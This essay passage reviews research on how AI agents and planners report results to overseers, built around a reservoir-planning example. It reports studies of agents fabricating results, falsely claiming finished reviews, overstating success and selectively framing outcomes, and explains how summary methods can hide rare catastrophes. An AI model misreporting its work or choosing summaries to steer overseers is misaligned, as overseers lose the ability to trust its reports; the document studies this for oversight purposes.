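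In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that the pressure can change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. Yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Codex went from 3 supportive conclusions to 5, so not all agents share this weakness.

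Claude Code more often reached a supportive conclusion by setting no standard for support than by loosening one, which it seldom did. With the new instructions, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a supportive conclusion. Under neutral instructions, 9 plans had no such rule, and only 2 of those runs found support. A planner could do the same with the reservoir by reporting all four counts for Plan A correctly and then calling the plan "safe" by a standard it chose afterwards.

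The studies disagree on the effect of a stated belief. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, neither the average estimates nor the conclusions changed detectably. Differences in procedure may explain the disagreement. The agents in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* had to search for ten rounds and then report a single result, which gives a belief many chances to influence the result, while Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents organise their own work and averaged over every estimate they produced. The studies also used different models. If the procedure is the cause, the risk is higher for a planner that must illustrate 10,000 runs with one story.

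### Evidence the agent never reads

Selection can also happen earlier, when a research agent searches for documents and reads some of them before writing a report with citations. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that the report may be faithful to everything the agent read and still differ from the available evidence. If an early document supports a claim, the agent runs similar searches, finds more supporting documents, and may stop before it finds the counterevidence.

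The main experiment used 200 medical review questions with 3,169 studies. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supported and how strongly. Two language models searched the same studies with either the supporting or the opposing evidence at the top. Changing only the order moved the average score of the studies they read by 0.24. A correction that gives more weight to studies the agent was unlikely to pick, combined with predictions for the ones it didn't read, reduced this to 0.15. The correction works only if the system logs the agent's probability of picking each study. Both models were small by current standards, and the target was the average score of a fixed collection of studies, not the medical truth.

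Tree search is the closest parallel in planning. If the first few runs through a branch go badly by chance, the search may give that branch very few more. A summary could then describe the run log perfectly and still reflect that bad luck, so an overseer needs to know how many runs each rejected option received.

### Errors and inventions

Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored existing records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model or improve a hardware design. Of the results that agents took as improvements, only 16% in the training task and 29% in the hardware task were better than the run's best so far. Later experiments built on 91% and 52% of these supposed improvements, respectively. An agent that mistakes a result for an improvement will report it without intending to select, and each experiment that builds on the mistake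 makes the final account look better supported than it is.

The same thing happens in ordinary software work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the task. In one example, an agent announced that its new code would create some missing database tables, but the code discarded every command that would have created them. The agent hadn't checked whether the repair worked, so it had no failed test to hide.

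Some agents go beyond selective reporting and invent work or results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine frontier agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers to existing research in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most commonly because they claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The contradictory numbers could be honest mistakes or fabrications. Bertran and colleagues saw clearer fabrication in their pilot runs, where some agents wrote confident reports with entirely made-up results, which was one reason they added an auditor who could read the transcripts.

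### Claims of finished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies on current models' honesty about their own work, measured whether agents opened the files they were supposed to review. Its five tasks, together called OverclaimBench, included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The files were small enough for every model to handle, and agents were told to explain how they had scoped their review. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as covered if a single line unique to that file had reached the agent.

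In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) across 12 models, the agents left at least one file entirely unread. A language model then judged how the final reports described this.

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap out | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Counting both false claims and omissions, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 runs, and it never left the gap out without also making that claim. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in 8 runs and simply left the gap out in 54. A check for false statements alone would rate Grok as far more honest than Opus, although Grok misled more often.

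Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their users knew there was more to check. Requiring the agents to delegate work to subagents improved coverage but didn't make them more honest about the reviews that were still incomplete. Depending on the model, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those reviews.

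The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to test thoroughness after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. During design, they tried the tasks out mainly on Claude Opus. There were also only five tasks, and results varied considerably between them.

Developers know about the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic includes scores for "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, which describe each model's tests and risks. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic also writes that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. OpenAI had traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on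 impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came after that change, yet 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

OverclaimBench measures how AI systems report the work they did, which is related to but different from how they report simulated outcomes. It detects the kind of false claim a planner would make if it simulated 6,000 seasons and reported 10,000. A planner that simulated all 10,000 but left the 40 dam failures out of its report would pass, because it did the work it claimed.

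## How well can current systems put many outcomes into words?

A planner with no incentive to mislead could still write a poor page about Plan A, because it is hard to summarise thousands of outcomes accurately in a few sentences. Some researchers have built explainers, which describe a planner's behaviour or answer questions about it. Others have tried to measure how well a text matches a set of outcomes.

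### Choosing situations to show

An agent's strategy covers every situation it could face, and there may be millions of them. A strategy summary shows what the agent does in a few. Amir and colleagues define the task as choosing a fixed number of pairs from simulations of the agent, each pair being a situation and the action the agent takes there. One of their programs, HIGHLIGHTS, ranks situations by importance:

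$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *Q(s,a)* is the agent's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the reservoir is nearly full and a storm is coming. If the expected loss is 15 when the operators open the gates now and 400 when they wait, the importance is the difference, 385. In a dry week the options might differ by less than 1, so the summary would show the storm rather than the dry week.

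People who saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS judged the agents' abilities more accurately than people who saw baseline summaries. When the program selects situations only by importance, they are often similar, and participants did substantially better still when it also had to cover a range of situations.

The formula measures how much the choice of action matters, not how bad the outcome is, so it can leave out situations that a reader needs to know about before approving a plan. If the dam will fail whatever the operators do, every action has the same estimate, the importance is zero and the summary omits the situation. The estimates can also be poor. In a tree search, the average for a rarely tried action may come from two or three runs, and one unlucky run can make an ordinary situation look critical.

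Amir and colleagues suggest helping people choose between agents by showing situations in which the agents would act differently. This suits an overseer comparing Plan A with Plan B, because a situation in which both plans release the same amount of water doesn't help the overseer choose.

A reader also has to generalise from the situations in the summary to all the others. If a summary describes five occasions on which Plan B releases water before a storm, one reader may conclude that the plan's goal is to protect the dam, and work out from that what it would do elsewhere. Another may expect the same action whenever the situation looks similar.

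In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) wrote programs to simulate both kinds of reader. One used inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the agent's goal from the examples and planning accordingly. The other used imitation learning, predicting actions from those the agent took in similar situations. Each program received some summaries designed for it and some designed for the other, then predicted the agent's actions in situations the summary had left out.

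The tests used a simple grid world, a small version of Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment. In all three, each program predicted best from a summary designed for it. In the grid world, a summary designed for the other program led to poor predictions, even though it contained 48 examples. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, where summaries had 24 examples, some summaries led to better predictions than others when used by a program they weren't designed for.

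Lage and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know which program is more like a human reader. Amir and colleagues propose finding out by showing users a simple summary and asking what the agent would do in other situations. The same approach would work for a page about a reservoir plan. After the overseer reads the page, someone could ask how often the dam fails under Plan A and check the answer against the run log.

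### Answering questions from a search tree

Strategy summaries mostly describe actions, but an overseer may also want to know why the planner rejected an alternative. The program by Kowalski and colleagues gives such explanations for more than 1,400 board games. It uses rules to select statistics from the search tree and templates to turn them into sentences. It doesn't use a language model, so the numbers in the text match those in the tree.

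These summaries can still mislead. In one position in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the program had 221 possible moves and ran 4,671 repetitions. Its summary described the position as balanced and gave the chosen move a 54.91% chance of winning. But it also listed 89 moves as a "highly likely win" and reported that the best alternative was better by 45.09%, which would make that alternative a certain win.

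A player who believed this would think the program had thrown the game away. But the chosen move had received 1,111 visits, while the others averaged about 16 each and one had only 5. The extreme estimates probably come from a few simulated games that happened to end the same way. The text explained the choice using a second statistic, based on all the simulated games in which the player made the move at any point. Giving the number of visits behind each estimate would have been more helpful.

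Kowalski and colleagues find their templates repetitive and too technical, and are trying a language model to improve the wording. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025), An, Wang and colleagues already use language models but leave the calculations to ordinary code. Their planner assigns vehicles to passengers in a paratransit service, which provides door-to-door trips for people who can't easily use regular buses.

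When a user asks about a decision, a language model sorts the question into one of 26 types and translates it into a formal statement. Code evaluates the statement on the search tree, and a language model words the result. Some questions need a number from one point in the tree, and others need an average over many points. Comparisons between branches use computation tree logic, a formal language for claims about branching futures. Two such claims about the reservoir would be:

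$$\mathrm{EF}\ \textit{failure} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AG}\ \neg\textit{failure}$$

The first means that the dam eventually fails on at least one path from here, and the second means that it never fails on any path. Under Plan A the first is true and the second is false, and code can establish this without having to judge what to mention. But the result applies only to paths that the search explored. A branch with only two runs may contain no failures just because it has so few runs.

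An and colleagues tested the system on 620 questions, repeating each three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency. With Llama 3.1 as the language model, 68% of first answers passed, compared with 26% when the model answered directly. For the GPT models, the rate rose from 42% to 72%. So about three in ten answers still failed, although the check can be wrong. The scores don't show whether the model failed by mistranslating the question or by wording a correct result badly.

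This approach takes a lot of preparation because experts must write new question types and scoring code for each new planning problem. The system that Lu and colleagues published in May 2026 drops the formal statements. A language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the situation and action a question is about. Hand-written rules, with a person involved, then determine whether the saved tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point in the tree, without restarting the search. The language model then writes an answer from the statistics.

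The extra simulations could be very useful to an overseer, who may ask what would have happened if the operators had released water on the first day, an option the search tried only twice. Without new runs, the system would have to guess or decline to answer. But the log needs to label the new runs separately. The planner didn't have them when it chose the plan, so an answer that mixes them with the original evaluated set would exaggerate the evidence behind the choice.

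Lu and colleagues tested the system with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid while avoiding holes. The model identified the right situation for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. The rules for judging whether the tree had enough evidence were correct every time. The researchers didn't evaluate the extra simulations separately.

Of the 21 final answers, 15 passed all the checks. With so few questions, the long-run pass rate could be from about 48% to 89%. The checks were also lenient. They looked for keywords, such as the chosen action and the risk, so an answer could pass with the wrong number.

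### A FrozenLake answer with two risk figures

One published answer explains why the agent chose to move left from square 6. It opens with the decision, gives reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and ends with a list of data.

| Action | Risk in the explanation | Risk in the data list | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | not given | 58.4% | −0.733 |
| Down | 34.1% | 78.4% | −0.789 |
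| Right | 60.0% | 60.0% | −0.761 |
| Up | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

According to the explanation, the agent rejected Down and Right because they were so risky. This makes sense if the risk of moving down is 78.4%, but not if it is 34.1%, which would make Down the safest of the three actions.

The rules of the game can show which figure is plausible. On the standard four-by-four map, square 6 has a hole on its left and another on its right. The agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and slips to each side a third of the time. An agent that tries to move down therefore has a two-thirds chance of sliding into a hole. If the test used this map and the risk figure counts falls, 34.1% is far too low.

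The comparison between Left and Right has a less obvious fault. On the standard map, both moves have the same one-third chance of an immediate fall. Their risks in the data list are 58.4% and 60.0%, but the figure for Left comes from 363 visits and has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. A more faithful answer would be that Left and Right looked about equally good and both were better than Down.

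The answer doesn't mention Up. Lu and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether a missing action was unavailable, barely explored or just ignored. On the standard map, Up is as dangerous as Down on the first step, so the omission probably didn't matter here. It could matter in a reservoir report, where the missing option might be Plan B.

Lu and colleagues discuss the missing action but not the conflicting risk figures. A program that compared every number in the text with the saved tree could catch the wrong figure. Catching the omission would require a list of the actions that every answer has to cover. Llama 3.3 is well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer such errors.

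### Measuring a summary against samples

Keyword checks can't show whether a text conveys a whole range of outcomes. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter measure in *SelfReflect*. They define an ideal summary as one from which a reader can predict a new answer exactly as well as from the samples themselves. That definition is hard to apply directly to free text, so they turned it into a fill-in-the-blank test.

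The test starts with a question, 50 answers sampled from a language model, and a summary of the range of answers. A program draws a fresh answer from the same model and hides one word. A second model, the judge, then predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 samples. The program repeats this for the other words, apart from very common ones such as "the", and for 50 fresh answers. The score is the average distance between the judge's two predictions:

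$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w}\Big|\,p(w \mid S, Y_{-i}) - p(w \mid R, Y_{-i})\Big|\right]$$

*S* is the summary, *R* the set of samples, and *Y*₋ᵢ the fresh answer without its *i*-th word. The sum runs over every word *w* that the judge could predict. A score of zero means that the judge always makes the same prediction from the summary as from the samples.

In an example from the paper, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister, and the hidden word is the surname after "Edmund". From the summary, the judge gives Barton 70%, Deakin 28% and Fisher 1%. From the samples, it gives 78%, 18% and 1%. If all other words count as one group, with 1% and 3%, the distance is

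$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.08 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.02) = 0.10$$

Kirchhof and colleagues prove that hiding single words is enough to compare whole sets of answers, if every word always has some chance of appearing. When two sentences differ in one word, the predictions for that word determine how much more likely one sentence is than the other. Changing one word at a time can turn any sentence into any other of the same length. So if the predictions match for every hidden word, the relative likelihoods of all sentences match too, and so do the full distributions. The proof concerns exact predictions, which a real judge model only approximates.

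Another example shows how the score changes with the summary. The question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Four of seven sampled answers name Röntgen, two name Lorentz and Zeeman, and one names Becquerel.

| Summary | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 0.102 |
| All candidates, with Becquerel as the most likely | 0.092 |
| All candidates, with Röntgen as the most likely | 0.084 |
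| The same, with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 0.078 |

The ranking is sensible, but a score of 0.078 means little without the other scores for comparison. Part of the score reflects a detail about Zeeman's work that the summary left out, and part is noise.

For a larger test, Kirchhof and colleagues sampled answers to 3,000 questions and had a language model write better and worse summaries of the answers. They compared SelfReflect with an ordinary language-model judge, which reads the samples and the summary and rates how well they match from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of pairs in which each measure scored the better summary higher.

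| What is wrong with the worse summary | SelfReflect | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| It changes key facts | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| It omits some possibilities and details | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| It is cut short and loses details | 93.1% | 59.9% |
| It gives only the most common answer | 85.3% | 19.4% |
| It lists the answers without likelihoods (better summary uses words) | 72.8% | 34.6% |
| It lists the answers without likelihoods (better summary uses percentages) | 80.1% | 35.1% |

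The ordinary judge was excellent at spotting false statements but poor at spotting omissions. So an overseer who asks a language model whether a summary is accurate could get a confident yes even if the summary leaves out the dam failures. The judge was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, which makes this a somewhat unfair test of current models. However, SelfReflect did much better with the same model. Ties may also explain some of the judge's low figures.

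People broadly agree with SelfReflect. In a study with 200 questions, five raters chose which of two summaries better described ten sampled answers. SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was close to the 0.72 between individual raters, while the ordinary judge reached 0.52.

### Can a model describe its own answers?

Kirchhof and colleagues then used the measure to find out whether language models can describe the range of answers they would give. They tested 20 models in several ways. The simplest was to take only the model's top answer. They also asked the models to summarise all the answers they considered possible, with or without reasoning first. Finally, they sampled answers from a model and gave them back to it to summarise. The table shows four of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

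| Model | Top answer only | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a summary did slightly better than giving the top answer in a few models. In the rest it did no better, and often did worse. The top answer is hard to beat because models give the same answer every time to many questions (about half of them for Qwen2.5 72B), and that answer is then the ideal summary. Models trained specifically to reason were no better at describing their own answers without help.

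The summaries often offered alternatives that the model never gave as answers. Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summary listed several possible answers about 85% of the time when its samples disagreed, and still did so about two-thirds of the time when they all agreed. A reader therefore learns little about whether the samples disagreed from how uncertain the summary sounds.

One question was which A-road passes through both Preston and Harrogate, in northern England. Qwen2.5 72B answered A65 in seven of ten samples and A59 in the other three. According to its reasoned summary, no single A-road passes through both.

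Summarizing samples fixed most of this. Summaries of 20 samples beat the top answer for nearly every model, and summaries of ten were almost as good. Summaries that people wrote from the samples for Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, while the model's own scored 88 (lower is better). Kirchhof and colleagues also tried training a model on 10,000 summaries of samples, so that it could write them without samples. Its score improved from 93 to 87 on the questions it had trained on, but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same collection.

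Other work suggests that reasoning can sometimes help. *Read Your Own Mind*, by Podolak and Verma, studied the confidence scores that DeepSeek R1-32B gave for its answers. The model was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then gave a score. Reasoning at length before answering made the scores much more useful. But a model could give an accurate confidence score for one answer without being able to list the other answers it might give.

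All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

### From short answers to a planner's runs

The result about samples is encouraging for planners, because a run log is already a collection of samples. A model writing from memory at the end of a long planning session is much like one describing its own answers unaided, so it would be better to give the writing model the log.

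The summary's accuracy also depends on how much of the log the model receives. Plan A's dam fails in 0.4% of runs, so the chance that 20 random runs include no failure is 0.996²⁰, or about 92%. With 100 runs, the chance is still 67%. A model could therefore describe its 20 runs perfectly and never mention the dam. Ordinary code should first count the outcomes of all 10,000 runs, then give the model those counts and a few individual runs as illustrations.

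SelfReflect has a similar weakness when used to check the finished page, because it compares the summary with only 50 samples. A random sample of 50 of Plan A's runs would contain no dam failure about 82% of the time. The sample would need about 750 runs to have a 95% chance of including one.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the score doesn't depend on how harmful an outcome is. Suppose the hidden word is the outcome of a season under Plan A, and a reader relies on one of two summaries.

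| Outcome | Run log | Summary that omits dam failure | Summary with a one-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flooding | 82.0% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Flooded farmland | 15.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Flooded streets | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Dam failure | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Distance from the log | 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Mean loss | 11.62 | 3.62 | 11.53 |

The summary that omits dam failure scores better on the distance formula than the one with the one-point error. But its reader would estimate Plan A's mean loss at 3.62, less than a third of the true figure, and would prefer Plan A to Plan B. One remedy is to multiply each difference by the outcome's loss before adding them up. The omission then scores about 70 times worse than the one-point error. The overseer has to agree with the loss values, because they now affect which summary counts as faithful.

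Kirchhof and colleagues designed the measure for short factual answers, but a record of a run is longer and might describe each week's rain, the gate positions and the final damage. If the program hid every word in turn, most of the score would depend on details that have little to do with the decision. An evaluator could instead hide only the words for the outcome and its main causes.

SelfReflect also does not account for length. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that 50 sampled answers pasted together would probably score very well without being a useful summary. The equivalent for a planner is handing over the run log. Scores are therefore comparable only between summaries of about the same length.

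Checking a page that consists mainly of counts may not require a judge model. In a test on multiple-choice questions, where summaries gave exact percentages, SelfReflect was slightly worse than the ordinary judge at ranking summaries of a single question. Kirchhof and colleagues could calculate the true distance directly from those percentages. An overseer's staff could do the same with a table of outcomes and use a judge model only for the surrounding text.

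The remaining difficulty is summarising many different outcomes. A model's summaries of its sampled answers were short and clear when there were only two or three different answers, but became long lists when there were many. For example, when asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a youth organisation, Qwen2.5 72B produced a summary with eleven possible awards. No two runs in a planner's log are identical, so the writer has to sort them into groups, and a careless grouping can hide the worst outcomes.

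### Simulations told as stories

Public health researchers have used language models to describe simulations since 2022. *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (Giabbanelli and Agrawal, 2025) traces how these systems developed. The first used GPT-3 to explain models of obesity and suicide one sentence at a time, but it made grammatical mistakes and left out parts of the models. By 2024, newer systems wrote coherent paragraphs that scored high for coverage and faithfulness.

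Those systems explained how a simulation works, including which factors raise the risk of suicide. Later ones also describe what happens when the simulation runs. A 2025 system tells the life story of one simulated person, including where they lived and how they dealt with stress, and readers in a study found it immersive.

There is demand for such text. Giabbanelli and Agrawal cite earlier research in which participants did not want to search through tables of results or watch a simulation run. But a life story describes only a single run. Even if it matches the log in every detail, it doesn't show how many simulated people had similar lives, so it needs that number beside it, as does a story about one reservoir season.

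Language models summarise documents well. In a clinical study that Giabbanelli and Agrawal cite, physicians rated 81% of model-written summaries as equal to or better than those of medical experts. Simulation output is harder to summarise because, unlike most documents, a run log has no author who has made clear what matters in it.

Different readers also need different information. In Giabbanelli and Agrawal's example of a simulation for planning a hospital's layout, administrators want to know about staffing and patient flow, doctors about delays between departments, and patients about finding their way around. Yet every system in their review writes the same kind of summary for everyone, and no study had examined which parts of a simulation to explain to which audience. Giabbanelli and Agrawal propose interviewing each group about its needs, generating summaries to match, and revising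 them after feedback.

Tailoring summaries of plans to different readers could make them more useful, but it also lets a writer justify leaving things out. A page for farmers near the reservoir might compare only how often farmland floods, which is 15% of runs under Plan A and 32% under Plan B. The farmers would probably support Plan A without learning that its dam fails twenty times as often as Plan B's. Pages for different readers can differ in emphasis and vocabulary, but each should include the outcomes that could change the decision.

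## Which runs should a short summary include?

A page has room for only a few of Plan A's 10,000 runs. In the reservoir example, the most common outcome is a season without flooding under both plans, so showing it doesn't help the overseer choose. The median run doesn't help either, because its loss is also the same under both plans. "Median" is also ambiguous when a run is a whole season, since the season with the median rainfall may not be the one with the median damage.

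The average loss distinguishes the plans, but no single season has a loss of 11.62 or 8.19. Averaging whole runs is even riskier. If a storm floods the farmland in every run, but arrives in the third week in half of the runs and in the sixth week in the other half, the average run has two half-sized storms and perhaps no flood.

The best and worst cases are also the same under both plans, with losses of 1 and 2,000. The worst case depends partly on the number of runs. A hundred runs of Plan A would probably miss the dam failure, while 1,000 runs have a 98% chance of including one. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) adds that a band from minimum to maximum doesn't show whether the spread comes from a single shock, a different storyline or uncertainty about how the system works. An overseer might want a bigger spillway if the cause is a shock, but a better simulator if it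 is uncertainty about the system.

Choosing a few runs at random prevents the writer from picking flattering ones, as long as someone else makes the draw. But a random sample of five runs of Plan A has a 37% chance of including no flooding and only a 2% chance of including a dam failure.

### Runs that stand for other runs

Stochastic programming, the mathematics of optimising decisions with random inputs, has a more systematic method called scenario reduction. In this field, a "scenario" is one possible course of the inputs, such as a season's rain, with a probability attached. Scenario reduction replaces a large set of scenarios with a few weighted ones. Researchers developed it because problems with thousands of scenarios can take too long to solve, but the same calculation can choose runs for a short summary.

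Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, start with *N* scenarios that have probabilities *p*ᵢ, and a function *c(i,j)* that measures the distance between two scenarios. The aim is to keep a small set *K* that is as close as possible to the original distribution. They measure closeness by the cheapest way to move all the probability onto the kept scenarios, where moving costs probability times distance. They prove that the cheapest way is to move each dropped scenario's probability to the nearest kept one, so the remaining error is

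$$D(K) = \sum_{i \notin K} p_i \min_{j \in K} c(i,j)$$

Each kept scenario's weight is its own probability plus the probabilities of the dropped scenarios that are closer to it than to any other kept scenario. In a summary, this weight appears as the number of runs the scenario represents.

Finding the best set is harder. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five runs from 10,000, and Römisch (2009), in *Scenario Reduction Techniques in Stochastic Programming*, notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Forward selection is a practical shortcut:

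1. For each run, calculate the error that would remain if it were the only one kept, and keep the run with the smallest error.
2. Try each remaining run alongside those already kept, and add the one that leaves the smallest error.
3. Repeat until the page is full, then calculate the weights.

Forward selection never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best set. Backward reduction instead deletes runs one at a time. Römisch recommends forward selection when keeping up to a quarter of the scenarios, and a one-page summary always falls within that limit. Heitsch and Römisch made both algorithms faster in *Scenario reduction algorithms in stochastic programming* (2003).

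For Plan A, let the distance between two runs be the difference in their losses. If the only run kept has no flooding, the error is

$$0.15\times 9 + 0.026\times 49 + 0.004\times 1999 \approx 10.62$$

The first pick is a run without flooding, because keeping only a run with flooded farmland would leave an error of 16.38. The second pick is a run with a dam failure, which reduces the error to 2.62. Adding a run with flooded farmland instead would reduce it only to 9.00, and one with flooded streets only to 9.15. The table gives the full order, with the remaining error in brackets.

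| Pick | Plan A, difference in loss | Plan A, kind of outcome only | Plan B, difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flooding (10.62) | No flooding (0.18) | No flooding (7.19) |
| 2 | Dam failure (2.62) | Flooded farmland (0.03) | Flooded streets (3.27) |
| 3 | Flooded farmland (1.04) | Flooded streets (0.004) | Flooded farmland (0.39) |
| 4 | Flooded streets (0) | Dam failure (0) | Dam failure (0) |

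In the middle column, the distance is 0 for two runs with the same kind of outcome and 1 for any other pair. Flooded farmland then comes second and dam failure last, because only the frequency of each outcome matters. Even squaring the differences in loss, a common variant, changes the first pick to flooded farmland, because its loss of 10 is closest to the mean of 11.62.

The last column shows how summaries can mislead an overseer who is comparing plans. If a writer applies the method to each plan separately and keeps three runs, Plan A's page includes a dam failure and Plan B's doesn't. The overseer may conclude that the dam can't fail under Plan B, although it failed in two of that plan's runs. The writer can avoid this by showing the same kinds of outcome for both plans.

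In practice, the distance often compares inputs rather than losses. Two seasons with almost the same rain would then be close together, even if the dam just holds in one and fails in the other. The formula for the distance also affects which scenarios are chosen. *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020) used forward selection to choose ten of 365 daily electricity demand profiles, once with each of two distances. The weekend days in one selection were a winter Sunday, a summer Sunday and an autumn Saturday. In the other, they were two autumn Saturdays, a spring Saturday and a spring Sunday, with none from summer or winter.

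Choosing a distance therefore means deciding which differences matter, and that decision affects the overseer. A writer who wanted to keep the dam off a three-run page could choose the distance in the middle column and still truthfully say that an algorithm picked the runs.

A few runs also leave out a great deal when the outcomes are varied. Dupačová and colleagues tested their methods on 729 scenarios for a week of electricity demand, and expressed the error as a percentage of the error from keeping only the best single scenario. Keeping about half of the scenarios left an error of about 10%. With forward selection, ten scenarios left 48%, five left 58% and two left 82%. So even the best five runs that forward selection finds can leave out more than half of the variety that the best single run leaves out.

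### Runs that lead to the right plan

A small set of runs can represent the whole distribution poorly and still lead to the right decision. In *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization*, Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (2021) judge a reduced set of scenarios by its "implementation error". They find the best plan for the reduced set, apply it to all the original scenarios, and measure how much worse it does than the best plan for the full set. If the two plans are the same, the error is zero.

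Under this standard, a writer can merge very different seasons. Suppose one season has a sudden autumn storm and another has weeks of steady rain, but each plan's loss is the same in both. Either season can represent both without changing which plan is chosen. A season can also replace two others if its loss under every plan is the average of theirs.

To apply this to the reservoir, suppose the planner tested both plans on the same 10,000 seasons of weather, with the following results. Each plan's totals are the same as before.

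| Seasons | Loss under Plan A | Loss under Plan B | A's loss minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,200 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| 260 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 38 | 2,000 | 50 | 1,950 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The plans do equally well in 7,262 of the seasons, so those seasons don't affect which plan is better. Plan A does better in 2,700 seasons, and Plan B does much better in 38.

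Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, propose using regret as the distance. If season *j* stands for season *i*, the regret is

$$r(i,j) = L(x_j, i) - L(x_i, i)$$

where *L(x,i)* is the loss of plan *x* in season *i*, and *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the best plans for seasons *i* and *j*. It is the extra loss from preparing for *j* and then getting *i*. They prove that, with this distance, forward selection's first pick always leads to the best decision that any single scenario can give.

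A reader who sees a season in which Plan A does better will choose Plan A, with an average regret of 38 × 1,950 / 10,000 = 7.41. If the summary instead shows one of the 38 seasons in which the dam fails only under Plan A, the reader will choose Plan B, and the average regret falls to 3.98. A season in which the plans tie doesn't help the reader choose. The first run picked is therefore one of the 38, and the reader chooses the plan with the lower mean loss.

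But the page would contain only one season, in which the dam fails under Plan A, to represent all 10,000. The overseer would choose the right plan for a very wrong reason. The regret method also leaves out the two seasons in which the dam fails under both plans. Those seasons don't affect the choice between A and B, but they matter a lot to an overseer who could reject both plans and strengthen the dam.

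The first pick also depends on the loss assigned to a dam failure. Lowering that loss from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces the average regret from choosing Plan A to 3.61 and changes the first pick to a season in which Plan A does better. Keutchayan and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who wants to avoid risk may need different scenarios from one who cares only about the average.

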